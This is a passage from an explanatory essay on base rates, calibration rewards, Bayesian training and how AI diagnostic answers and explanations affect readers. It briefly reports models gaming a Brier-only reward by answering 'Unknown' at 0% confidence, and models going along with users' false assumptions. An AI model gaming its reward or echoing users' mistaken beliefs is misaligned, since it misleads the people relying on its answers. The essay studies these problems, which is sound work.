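The medical example shows how much selection can matter. It has 90 cases of the rare disease, 1,000 of the common illness and 500 of everything else. If a journal were 100 times as likely to publish a case of the rare disease as a case of anything else, the ratio among published cases would be 9,000 to 1,000 to 500, and 86% would be of the rare disease.

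| Fixed answer | Right about published cases | Right about all patients |
|---|---|---|
| "The rare disease" | 86% | 6% |
| "The common illness" | 10% | 63% |

A high score on the journal's selected cases doesn't show that a system will weigh common and rare diseases properly for ordinary patients. A system that always named the rare disease would score very well on those cases but be useless in a clinic. Always naming the common illness would have the opposite result.

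This makes Microsoft's other result more informative. On more typical emergency department cases, its system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%, so its advantage doesn't depend on rare diseases alone. But emergency patients are sicker than most people who ask a chatbot about a lump, so the base rates would differ again. The comparison also left out specialists, who would normally take over the hardest cases, as 凤凰网 notes.

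### Why framing might have these effects

Researchers have proposed several causes, but have tested few of them directly.

One possible explanation is that developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer answers that accept their assumptions. Sambara and colleagues think this training may discourage models from correcting patients, and Zuo and colleagues warn that feedback from biased patients could reward answers that confirm their mistakes. The BASIL results fit this explanation, because the models gave more weight to an opinion when the user held it. But nobody in these studies compared models before and after such training. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the effect of order in the consultations with two conditions, where the patient expressed no opinion to agree with.

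Another proposed cause is that people write about remarkable things more than common ones. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models reproduce patterns of explanation from human writing without checking them against the world. They say a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. By the same reasoning, a model trained on many reports of rare diseases might suggest them too often. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it experimentally.

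The radiology study gives some reason to doubt a strong version of this idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the correct diagnoses when it was told about the quiz, which should have made little difference if it already gave rare diseases as much weight as a quiz warrants. By default, it apparently gave them less weight than that, though possibly still too much for a clinic. The study can't rule this out because it included no ordinary patients.

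There is better evidence that framing affects which facts a model collects. Kesmen and colleagues gave unfinished consultations to fresh copies of four open models and had each copy list the diagnoses that the evidence supported so far. The copies couldn't see which diagnosis the interviewing model favored. At the start, the opening diagnosis appeared on these lists 8 percentage points more often than an equally severe second one. By the time the interviewing model stopped asking questions, the gap was 16 points, though that figure is highly uncertain. The models had apparently asked more about the diagnosis they already favored. This would also help explain why o1-mini did worse with other models' conversations than with its own, since even a careful reasoner can reach the wrong conclusion from one-sided evidence.

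Finally, a model may rely on the user's suggestion because the question contains no base rate. This is plausible because recent models answer almost perfectly when a problem states the base rate and they can work through the calculation. The radiology results also show that a sentence about the source of the cases can change a diagnosis. But missing information can't be the whole cause, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often went along with assumptions that the researchers had just told them were false. A direct test would ask about the lump with and without naming lymphoma, and with and without stating that 1% of such lumps are lymphoma. If the missing base rate is the cause, stating it should bring a model's answer close to 3% when the patient names the disease.

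## How training can make a model's probabilities match the evidence

Developers can try to correct a model's probabilities by changing how they score its answers. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores what a model writes and then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. That works well for mathematics and programming, but it doesn't penalize a model for overstating its confidence. Similarly, a doctor paid only for correct diagnoses would lose nothing by claiming to be 95% sure of all of them.

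This scoring also rewards guessing, as Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025; later version in *Nature*). If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose a penalty for wrong answers. As Tan, Lin and colleagues describe it in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence below which the examiner would rather have no answer.

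With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so a model does better by abstaining. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the same answer earns 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving.

### What a wrong probability costs

A developer can ask a model for a probability and score that, instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining. The Brier score, which Douven used to compare his simulated reasoners, works for this. For a single claim, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

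Suppose a claim is 60% likely to be true. Stating 60% costs 0.4² = 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is false, so the expected cost is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Stating 95% costs almost nothing if the claim is true but 0.9025 if it is false, and the expected cost rises to 0.3625. In general, if the true probability is p and the stated one is q,

expected cost = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

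The first term depends only on how uncertain the claim is. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so no figure has a better expected score than 60%. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, stating what one believes gives the best expected score.

Some reasonable-looking penalties don't train a model to state the probability that matches the evidence. Suppose a claim is 60% likely to be true, and the penalty is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), without squaring it. The average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

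Used alone, the Brier score has a different problem, which is that it doesn't reward correct answers. A model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and says so, receives an average penalty of 0.24, but it can avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0%. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions they used. Models that learned to do this sometimes just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%.

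### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two scores into a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². A 60% answer earns 0.36, a 30% answer earns 0.09, and an answer with no chance of being right earns 0. They proved that a model does best under this reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. In the medical example, the reward favors "the common illness, 63%" and gives nothing extra for a lovelier explanation.

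The reward that Damani and colleagues used is closely related to Kalai's penalty. Suppose a model states its confidence, and an examiner then draws the threshold t at random and counts the model as answering only if its confidence is above t. If the examiner draws t with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones, the average score under Kalai's penalty is exactly that reward. Tan and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

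Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily can make a model less accurate. If the penalty counts double, the average reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so a model does better to give up on any question it would probably get wrong. With the doubled penalty, Tan's small model answered 10% of the hardest questions in one dataset correctly, compared with 21% when it was rewarded only for correctness. On the easiest questions its accuracy fell less, from 63% to 53%. With the single penalty, accuracy hardly changed at either level. The doubled penalty did no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so developers can't count on noticing a bad reward quickly.

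Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on questions that required it to combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tried the model on six other tests. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. The table gives this average gap in percentage points.

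| Training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration gap, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy. On the unfamiliar tests, training on correctness alone made the model's confidence less reliable than before training, while the combined reward roughly halved the original gap between confidence and accuracy, to 21 points, which is still large. Training on mathematics problems produced similar results, with gaps of 10 points on mathematics and 25 elsewhere.

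Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its gap from 37 points to 34. Removing that analysis from the model trained with the combined reward raised its gap only from 3 points to 9.

A model can be calibrated without being informative if it always states the base rate, so the 3-point gap is less impressive than it looks. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% for every answer would have no gap, and its average Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The correctness-trained model scored 0.37 and the model with the combined reward scored 0.21, so stating one well-chosen probability for every answer could have produced most of the improvement. Llama 3 70B may have done the same with the hospital records, when its estimates for heart failure suddenly matched the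 overall frequency.

The confidences contained some information about individual answers. If we picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one would have the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the correctness-trained model. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards this kind of discrimination. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%. Stating 60% every time would give an average score of 0.24, but stating 90% for the first half and 30% for the second would give 0.15.

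### Several hypotheses at once

A patient's case usually calls for more than one possible diagnosis. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the combined reward so that a model gives three answers, each with its own confidence. On DDXPlus, the benchmark of medical cases, the calibration gap for the first diagnosis was 1 point, compared with 16 points for a model trained to list three diagnoses without a reward for its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead extends the combined reward by also using a confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

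The benchmark counts a diagnosis as correct if it appears on a reference list of plausible conditions for the case, so a confidence of 90% means a 90% chance that the list includes the disease. The chance that the patient has the disease may be far lower. The rare disease in the medical example might belong on every careful doctor's list, even though only 6% of patients with the symptoms have it.

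On questions with a single correct answer and missing information, the model had a version of the bad lot problem. The confidences for its three answers tended to add up to 100%, which left no probability for other answers, yet fewer than 30% of its lists contained the correct one. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries, and Puri and colleagues found that the model did not try leaving enough probability unassigned. Its calibration gap for the first answer was 31 points, compared with 13 for a model that gave only one answer.

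### Learning from an ideal Bayesian's guesses

These rewards all compare a model's answer with the truth. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to imitate a program that reasons correctly from the evidence, even when the program reaches the wrong answer.

The experiment simulates a travel agency. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which flight the user chose. Each user has hidden preferences that stay the same throughout, such as a strong preference for low prices and a weak one for early departures. There are 624 possible sets of preferences.

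The ideal reasoner, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally probable and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice. It recommends the flight that does best on average across all the sets that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities, rather than committing to the leading hypothesis about the user. It predicted the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after both one and five rounds, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. People in the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%.

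The researchers then trained two versions of each of three models. One version learned from examples in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user later chose. The other learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong, especially in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds on the flight task and on two tasks the models weren't trained on.

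| Task and model | Original | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
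| Web shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

An ideal Bayesian's guesses teach a student better than the right answers do, even though some of the guesses are wrong, perhaps because they depend only on evidence the student also has. In the medical example, a teacher who knew the truth would say "the rare disease" for 6 of 100 patients with the same symptoms, "the common illness" for 63 and something else for 31. A student who sees only the symptoms can't tell these patients apart, so the changing answers look like noise. An ideal Bayesian who sees only the symptoms says "the common illness" every time.

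The web shopping results matter most for practical use. The task involves real products, and an ideal Bayesian model would be hard to write for it because shoppers can want too many different things. Training on artificial flights still improved results on this task, though training directly on shopping helped more.

The results with 500 human participants were more mixed. The original models did well from the first round but did not improve. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) mention in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption was a poor prior for simulated users, whose preferences were all equally common, but a good one for real travelers. Models trained on the Bayesian's guesses improved from round to round and did better than those trained on true choices, but only some beat the original models.

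The models also did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. Qiu and colleagues think this is because the models coped better with people whose choices didn't match their stated preferences. The Bayesian Assistant also initially assumed that a traveler is as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one, which probably hurt its performance because its reasoning was ideal only for users who fit its priors.

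### What the training changed inside the models

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without tracking anything like a probability. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Qiu's models do this, concentrating on Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses agreed with the Assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model was close to chance.

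The two trained versions also made different kinds of mistakes. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. For the model trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%, so more of its errors were choices that the evidence counted strongly against.

The researchers used probes to look for beliefs inside the models. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something from a network's internal activity, in this case the Assistant's probabilities for each of the user's preferences. The probes recovered these probabilities from both trained versions, more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one, but recovered almost nothing from the original model.

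A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the models' beliefs. They averaged a model's internal activity over 500 cases in which the evidence strongly favored one preference, then blended that average into its activity in a new case. If the recommendation depends on the belief, it should change whenever the new belief favors a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The Bayesian-trained model behaved as predicted 77% of the time, while the model trained on true choices did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Blending in a random pattern of the same size had hardly any effect on the Bayesian-trained model.

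The researchers then swapped beliefs between the models. Beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model raised the other model's score from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%, so the models differed both in the quality of their beliefs and in how they used them. In another experiment, the researchers used the Assistant's own formula to calculate the best flight from the beliefs the probes had read from each model. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model, but from 69% to 78% for the other model, which means the other model had information about the user that it wasn't using fully.

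The Bayesian-trained model therefore chose about as well as its beliefs allowed, and most of its remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs. This is good evidence that it learned more than a list of answers. But all the evidence comes from one task with four known features, and the researchers could change a belief only by altering many positions and layers of the network at once.

Accurate probabilities don't guarantee good decisions in other models either. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on cases where they could calculate the true posterior, including artificial clinical notes. One reward was 1 minus the squared difference between the model's probability and that posterior. They also had the model make decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for further evaluation, with a stated penalty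 for each kind of mistake. If the penalty is 9 for missing an infection and 1 for a false alarm, the right decision is to refer every patient whose probability of infection is above 10%, even though most of them may not be infected.

Training on probabilities alone made the model's probabilities more accurate but improved its decisions much less, unless it could see the probability it had just stated. Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but left the probabilities nearly as inaccurate as before. Training on a mixture improved both. Stronger models have less trouble. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors on the simplest versions of the task. But with its reasoning turned off, in 10% to 13% of cases it chose an action that didn't fit the probability, even when the researchers gave it that probability.

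### What good average scores can hide

A model can be well calibrated on average and still contradict itself. Suppose it tells a patient that her lump is 70% likely to be a cyst and, in a new conversation, that the same lump is 70% likely to be a swollen lymph node. If the lump has only one cause, at least one of these figures is too high. But the claims it rates 70% likely could still be true 70% of the time overall if it is underconfident about others. Average calibration can hide conjunction errors like Jev's in the same way.

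In theory, the Brier score discourages inconsistent probabilities, because the true posteriors minimize the expected score on every question and are consistent with each other. Trained models don't fully achieve this consistency. When Damani and colleagues added up their model's confidence in competing answers to the same question, the totals were close to 100% on the kind of question it had trained on but often higher on other kinds.

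Another difficulty is that many questions never get a definite answer. An election forecast can be checked against the result, but a patient whose symptoms go away may never find out what caused them. Developers can score the model against an expert's opinion instead, but the model then learns to predict what experts will say. If those experts share the preference for simple explanations that Lombrozo found, the model could be perfectly calibrated about their opinions and still overrate simple diagnoses.

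Even when the truth is known, training data have their own base rates, which affect a model before any reinforcement learning. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that learning to predict the next word uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the word that came next. So the first stage of training rewards accurate probabilities, but they are probabilities of words in text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* predicts that this will bias models toward outputs that are common in text, even in tasks where word frequency shouldn't matter, such as decoding a simple cipher.

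The same problem can arise with diagnoses. In the earlier example of a journal that favors unusual cases, 86% of the published patients with the symptoms had the rare disease. A model trained on those cases with a perfect scoring rule would learn to say 86%. Among ordinary patients, the correct figure is about 6%, so answering 86% would give an expected Brier loss of about 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the correct answer. The training would have worked as designed, so only different cases, or information about where a patient comes from, could correct the error.

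### Forecasting and guessing

Forecasting is the best test of whether a system can find a reasonable probability when nobody supplies the base rate, because the answers eventually become known and nobody can have memorized them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a benchmark that compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

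The best AI systems can therefore assign probabilities about as well as expert forecasters, at least on questions like these. This isn't true of AI systems in general, since a team of all 274 entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points per question. Because the contest compares finished systems, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training with a scoring rule.

Forecasting contests score the probabilities that forecasters give. When a test scores only answers, the penalty for guessing can change which of two models scores higher.

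Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 24 and declines the other 16. Another answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on 2 and declines the rest. If wrong answers lose no points, the first model scores 60 and the second 50. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, as in Kalai's test with a 75% threshold, the first scores −12 and the second 44. Developers who compete on tests without a penalty have little reason to discourage guessing.

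### Would this training help with suggested hypotheses?

No user suggested a wrong hypothesis to the model in the main experiments of these training studies. The closest test was by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who made some of a user's flight choices random. Three random choices reduced both trained models' agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, but misleading evidence is different from a patient's settled belief that they have lymphoma. We don't know whether any of these methods would protect a model from that kind of framing. Researchers could test this by running BASIL's comparison between a user's opinion and a stranger's before and after training.

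The combined reward could help if the training questions included suggestions that were right about as often as real patients' suggestions are. A model would then score best by giving each suggestion its proper weight. In the lymphoma example, it would raise its probability from 1% to 3%. Jumping to 50% would add about 0.22 to the expected Brier penalty, so the reward would strongly discourage it. Staying at 1% would add only 0.0004, so the model would have little incentive to make the smaller correction.

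The mix of correct and incorrect suggestions in the training data would also matter. If every suggestion were wrong, as in the experiment with stubborn simulated patients, a model would learn to rule out whatever the patient suggested. If the data contained no suggestions, the model would learn nothing directly from the reward about how much weight they deserve.

Scoring the final probability also wouldn't fix one-sided conversations, which probably caused o1-mini to lose accuracy when it judged transcripts from other models. A reward based only on the diagnosis and its stated probability has no effect on the rest of the reply, including any advice about chemotherapy.

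## What an AI system's answer should contain

Even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities must still select what to include in its reply. In the medical example, the patient's symptoms fit the rare disease best, but she is more likely to have the common illness. A system could tell her this in at least four ways.

| Form of answer | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Best explanation alone | The rare disease would explain your symptoms best. |
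| Most probable conclusion alone | You most likely have the common illness. |
| Ranked list | Common illness 63%, rare disease 6%, something else 31%. |
| Explanation with its probability | The rare disease would explain your symptoms best, but there is only about a 6% chance that you have it. |

All four answers can be true at once, but a patient who read only the first would probably have a very different idea of her health from one who read only the second.

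### What each form is good for

An explanation gives people something to check. If the rare disease usually causes a rash, the patient can point out that she doesn't have one, and her doctor can look for other signs of the disease. She can't dispute the figure of 63% unless she also knows where it came from. Similarly, a programmer who reads that a broken program may be loading an out-of-date file can open the file and check.

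Dellsén noted that a less probable hypothesis may be worth testing first if the test is easy. Suppose the file takes a minute to check and has a 6% chance of being the problem, while the database takes an hour and has a 63% chance. If the programmer starts with the file, finding the fault or ruling out both takes 1 + 0.94 × 60 minutes on average, or about 57. Starting with the database takes 60 + 0.37 × 1 minutes, or just over 60. When a check is this quick and a wrong guess does no harm, the explanation alone can be a good answer.

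The most probable conclusion is right more often than any other single answer, and people can act on it immediately. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need to know why it will probably rain. But "most likely" can mean anything from slightly ahead of the alternatives to nearly certain, and it doesn't tell the reader what the alternatives are. The patient would read the same sentence whether the chance of the rare disease was 30% or one in a million.

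A ranked list with probabilities gives her the alternatives too. The 31% for "something else" also lets her doctor see that the cause may not be on the list. That number is hard to find, and if nobody can estimate it, the system can report only how the listed causes compare, which is the limit Dellsén identified. That would still be more honest than giving percentages that add up to 100% because the system left out any cause not on its list.

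When an AI system gives an explanation with its probability, the patient has something to check and knows how far to believe it. This kind of answer suits a hypothesis that is improbable but worth knowing about. But it makes one hypothesis prominent, and a frightened patient may remember the disease and forget the 6%. The system could reduce this risk by naming the common illness first, or by explaining every item on the list, but the answer would then be longer.

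### When an improbable disease is worth a test

The patient needs more than "the rare disease" or "the common illness" to decide whether to have a test for the rare disease. Her decision also depends on how burdensome the test is and what happens if she has the disease and nobody finds it.

Suppose a missed case is 100 times as bad as having the test, and the test always finds the disease in time to prevent the harm. Her chance of having the disease is 0.057, so going without the test is, on average, 0.057 × 100, or 5.7, times as bad as having it. She should have the test, although she probably doesn't have the disease. Testing all 1,590 people with these symptoms would prevent 90 missed cases, which together would be as bad as 9,000 tests.

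False alarms don't necessarily change this. If the test also wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,500 people without the disease, and each false alarm counted as 10 for the worry and further tests it caused, the 75 false alarms would add 750. The total would be 2,340, still far below 9,000.

Ignoring false alarms, the test is worth having if the probability of the disease is above 1%, which is the loss from taking the test (1) divided by the loss from a missed case (100). If the test were a risky biopsy with a loss of 10, the threshold would be 10%, and the same patient, whose probability is 6%, should decline it. She therefore needs to know the probability, and a system can't choose for her without also having information about what she stands to lose.

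This is a good reason to mention some improbable diseases that are serious and treatable, but not all of them. If the costs are the same, a disease with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an expected cost of only 0.01, much less than the cost of the test. Listing twenty such diseases would mostly distract her from the one with a probability of 6%.

### How explanations affect readers

An explanation can change how plausible people find a claim even if it adds no evidence. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with 100 questions from two common-sense tests for AI systems, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the intended answer was "bedroom".

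For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against the intended answer, and the same for a wrong answer. For example, the argument against the answer "bedroom" was that many people share one. Participants read an answer with one or both of its arguments and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Ratings of answers without arguments came from an earlier study.

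| Argument shown | Social, intended answer | Social, wrong answer | General, intended answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments for the wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against the intended answers lowered their ratings by more than a point. Oddly, arguments for the intended answers also lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers take it to be only plausible. Part of the drop might also come from comparing two studies with different participants, but that can't explain why arguments for and against the wrong answers had opposite effects.

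The gap between the intended and wrong answers shrank in every condition with arguments. On the social questions, it fell from about 1.8 points without arguments to 1.0 with supporting arguments, and it was no larger when people read both sides.

This finding is a warning against systems that attach a persuasive argument to every hypothesis they list. It is less worrying for a system that argues only for what is probable, because the study had GPT-4o argue for wrong answers as often as for right ones. The study also covered only everyday questions. The arguments also swayed 17 language models that rated the same answers, so having a second model review an explanation may not remove the problem.

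The number of words in an argument hardly predicted how much it changed people's ratings. Mark Steyvers and colleagues got a different result in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Their participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

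The two studies asked people to judge different things. Anyone can decide whether a bedroom is private, but Steyvers's participants often couldn't answer the questions themselves, so they may have taken length as a sign of competence. A patient reading about a rare disease is probably in the same position.

Steyvers and colleagues also partly remedied this by rewording the explanations to reflect how confident the model was. People's estimates then came closer to the model's real accuracy, and people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This supports giving an explanation together with its probability. But neither team tested whether readers still take a figure like 6% seriously after a long and vivid account of the disease.

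### Whether models favor lovely explanations

Readers would have more reason for caution if models also tended to choose lovely explanations over likely ones. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that they do, because developers train models to write text that people find compelling. This is a reasonable worry about training on human ratings, but the paper does not test it. It also applies less clearly to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, though such training often does not score the explanation.

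The paper's experiments address the related question of whether a model's advice and explanations succeed together. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5. In the first task, it tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 changes to how a compiler turned them into machine code. For each program, it saw a few indirect measurements of the processor, proposed what was slowing the program down, chose a change and saw the result. In the second task, it chose among 24 changes to the training of a small image-recognition network and could see directly whether the network's errors were falling.

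| Task | Advice improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Network tuning | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler case, the model expected its change to speed up the program by helping the processor find data in its fastest memory more often. The program became about 1% faster, but the processor still failed to find data there 22% of the time, so the speedup must have had another cause. In one tuning case, the model correctly found that a new training method had made the network unstable, but its fix made the network's errors worse.

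The experiments were small, and two tasks are too few to show how common either pattern is. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned moved as predicted, which could happen by coincidence. In a side experiment on the compiler task, Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, and the average success rate of its advice never rose above about 33%. So the 72% may depend heavily on the setup. Nobody rated how lovely the explanations were, so the results can't show that the model preferred loveliness.

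The compiler and tuning results suggest that an AI system should give separate probabilities for a recommendation and the reason for it. Rejecting the compiler advice whenever its explanation was wrong would have meant losing many real improvements. The tuning diagnosis was usually right, but the advice based on it still fell short four times in ten.

### When people resist a bare probability

Courts have to act on uncertain evidence, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a high enough probability should settle a case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organizer sues one spectator, chosen at random, and has no other evidence. The probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1%. In an ordinary civil case, the person suing has to show only that the claim is more probable than not, yet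 most people think the man shouldn't lose. If he did, the organizer could win the same case against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

The psychologist Gary Wells tested this kind of reluctance in 1992 with a case about an accident caused by a bus. In one version, the evidence was that a company ran 80% of the buses on that road. In another, a witness who was right 80% of the time identified the bus as the company's. Participants thought it about equally probable in both versions that the company's bus was responsible, but they were much more willing to hold the company liable based on the witness.

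The participants used the base rate when they estimated the probability, so this isn't base-rate neglect. They just didn't think the base rate justified a verdict. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered one reason in 2012. The company would have run the same share of the buses whoever caused the accident, but the witness would probably have said something different if another company's bus had caused it. Similarly, the number of paying spectators barely depends on whether one man paid.

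Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think the trouble comes from treating legal proof as a matter of probability. On their relative plausibility theory, which they defended in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019), judges and jurors compare the two sides' explanations. In a civil case, the better explanation wins. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation that includes guilt and no plausible explanation that includes innocence. The rodeo organizer has no account of how this particular man got in, so he offers no better explanation than the defendant does.

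The theory also addresses a puzzle about claims with several parts. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless and that his actions caused her injury. If each is 60% probable and they are independent, the probability of both is only 36%. She seems to have proved each part of her claim but not the whole. Allen and Pardo would compare her whole story with the defendant's. If he says that he was careful and that something else caused the injury, his story is only 16% probable, so hers is better.

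But the defendant also shouldn't have to pay if he was careless but didn't cause the injury, or if he caused it despite being careful. Each of these has a probability of 24%. Adding the 16% chance that he was careful and didn't cause the injury, the probability that he owes nothing is 64%. This is the Disjunction Objection to IBE applied to a trial. Allen and Pardo allow a defendant to offer several alternatives at once, but weighing them together against a single story looks much like adding up probabilities.

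David Schwartz, Elliott Sober and other critics who favor probability have made a similar complaint about the theory as a whole, asking what "plausibility" means. If the more plausible story is simply the more probable one, the theory hasn't replaced probability. Dale Nance has argued that courts can keep a probability threshold if they also require reasonably complete evidence. The organizer could have issued tickets and kept the stubs, and a court might refuse to let him benefit from not doing so.

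The dispute isn't settled, but both sides want more information than the 50.1% figure. That information seems to matter most when a decision would blame or penalize someone. A patient does nobody an injustice by relying on how common her illness is. A school that uses an AI system to decide whether a student cheated is more like the rodeo organizer. Even an accurate probability wouldn't be enough, because the student needs to know what evidence points to her, apart from how common cheating is, so that she can challenge it.

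### Averaging over many explanations

A system can also use explanations to calculate a probability without choosing one as its answer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories that explain the observations, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The other would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

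Suppose the patient asks whether a drug will help her. It helps 80% of people with the rare disease, 10% of those with the common illness and 20% of those with something else. The average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 17%. A system that assumed she had the rare disease would tell her 80%, and one that assumed she had the common illness would tell her 10%.

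The proposal's main purpose is safety, since its developers want a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version. A component called the Predictor can estimate a probability directly, or it can average over statements that another component, the Explainer, proposes. The system can return those statements as an explanation along with the probability. It can also decline to answer if releasing the prediction seems too likely to cause harm.

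In theory, the design would treat users' suggestions sensibly. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, explains in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the training data would record most claims as facts about who said what. The Predictor would then take "I'm sure it's lymphoma" as evidence that a patient said so, and would have to estimate how probable lymphoma is in patients who say that. The 3% in the lymphoma example came from this kind of estimate.

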